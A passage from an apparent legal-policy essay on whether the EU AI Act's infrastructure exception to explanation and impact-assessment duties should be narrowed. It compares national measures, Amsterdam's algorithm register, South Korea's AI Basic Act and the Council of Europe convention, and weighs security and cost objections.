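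Gill-Pedro does not discuss infrastructure, but his argument extends easily to a city that runs its own gas network or traffic lights. The exception in Article 27 frees the city from the duty to make an assessment but does not forbid it to make one.

A national law requiring every public operator to carry out an assessment is harder to justify. Gill-Pedro writes mainly about authorities' own choices, which he likens to those of a consumer, rather than about laws that bind all operators. Recital 1 of the Act rules out national restrictions on the use of AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Article 2(11) allows stricter national rules to protect workers, which suggests that the legislators named the fields in which they wanted to allow such rules. A government could answer that requiring an assessment does not restrict the use of AI, and that it is only organising its own public sector.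 This argument is reasonable for a municipal gas network but weak for a private electricity company.

A member state could instead require network operators to give customers an explanation of any unplanned disconnection within two weeks, whether an AI system, a conventional relay or an engineer caused it. Such a law would regulate the supply of energy rather than the use of AI, so it is much less likely to conflict with the Act. The man with the ventilator would get an explanation without having to prove that the operator made a decision about him, but the walker would not get one, because nobody disconnected him.

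### Public algorithm registers

Operators can also publish information voluntarily. Amsterdam launched a public register of its algorithms in 2020. One entry describes how the city checks parked cars. Vehicles with cameras scan number plates, software checks each plate for a payment or permit, and an inspector reviews the images of cars with neither, in case the driver was only unloading. Residents can learn from the entry what data the city uses and when a person steps in, but not why they received a particular fine.

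A similar entry from the gas company could tell residents in advance that software can close the valve to their building, and whom to call if it does, without revealing where the sensors are. But an operator with an unreliable detector has the least reason to publish an entry, and residents cannot insist on one if the register is voluntary.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has a category of "high-impact" AI, which is roughly the counterpart of high-risk AI in the EU Act. The high-impact areas include energy supply, drinking-water production and the operation of transport systems, according to the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

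The explanation provision in Article 34 of South Korea's AI Framework Act has no exception for infrastructure. In the translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which Park reproduces in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), a business that provides high-impact AI must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data. The duty applies only as far as an explanation is technically feasible. Under Article 35, the business must also "endeavor" to assess effects on people's fundamental rights in advance. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* interprets this as encouragement, with the incentive that public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

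The resident without gas would probably be no better off in South Korea in practice, although the text of the law suggests she would be. According to Park, the science ministry's guidelines limit the energy and water entries to fully automated electricity or drinking-water supply, which appears to leave gas out. The duties also protect "users", and the ministry treats a company that buys and runs an AI system as a user. The vendor of a leak detector would therefore owe its duties to the gas company, and nobody would have to give the resident an explanation.

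Park considers this a serious mistake, because the people a system affects need protection more than the companies that operate it. The director of a Korean digital rights institute makes the same complaint about hospitals and employers in an interview with Kim (2026), *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The rights of 'affected persons'"). The resident might at least find a general description online, since businesses must post the key elements of their explanation plans, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, though they may leave out trade secrets. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry is holding off on most investigations and fines for the first year.

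The Korean example shows that covering critical infrastructure achieves little unless the law also specifies who must explain a decision to whom. Article 86 already specifies this well, so removing or narrowing its exception would have a more direct effect.

Park also argues that safety systems need a different kind of transparency from systems that judge people, one based on safety standards, testing protocols and incident logs. An entry in the incident log would help the resident, but proof that the detector had passed its tests would not explain why it cut off her gas.

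### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU signed it that day. Article 14 of the convention, on remedies, covers AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. It requires states to ensure that operators document relevant information about these systems and, where appropriate, that the people affected receive it. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. The people affected must also have an effective way to complain to an authority.

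Article 14 of the convention has no exception for infrastructure, but unlike Article 86 it binds states, so the resident could not invoke it directly against the gas company. The words "where appropriate" leave governments considerable discretion, and governments may exclude activities that protect national security, which some would say includes guarding a power station. EU members also apply EU rules among themselves on matters the convention covers, so ratification would not override the point 2 exception, though it would give critics a good argument that the EU should reconsider it.

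### The case against more duties

Opponents of narrowing the exception can fairly object that explanations that are harmless individually may together reveal too much. Someone planning an attack could set off small alarms at a substation, ask for an explanation each time and gradually learn what the system detects. A narrowed exception would reduce much of this risk, because the operator could withhold thresholds and detection methods. The operator would still have to judge each reply in light of earlier ones, which takes time and skill.

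Cost is a weaker objection to a right to an explanation than to the other changes, because the operator must already keep logs and have staff who understand the system's output. If it disconnects 3,000 households for the same reason, it could publish one explanation for nearly all of them and would need to reply individually only to people such as the man on the medical register. An impact assessment takes more work, and Article 27 would need an exception for emergencies.

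Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates AI and already demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly postponed deadlines. On that view, legislators should be removing duties. Her criticism is strongest against adding utilities' fraud models to Annex III. The customer needs only a letter explaining the decision, but the listing would also bring risk management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and the rest of the high-risk rules.

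Parliament and the Council could avoid most of that burden by putting the right in energy law. The Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers a right to an explanation. A similar article in the Electricity Directive could require the supplier to explain why it disconnected the family, without classifying its fraud model as high-risk.
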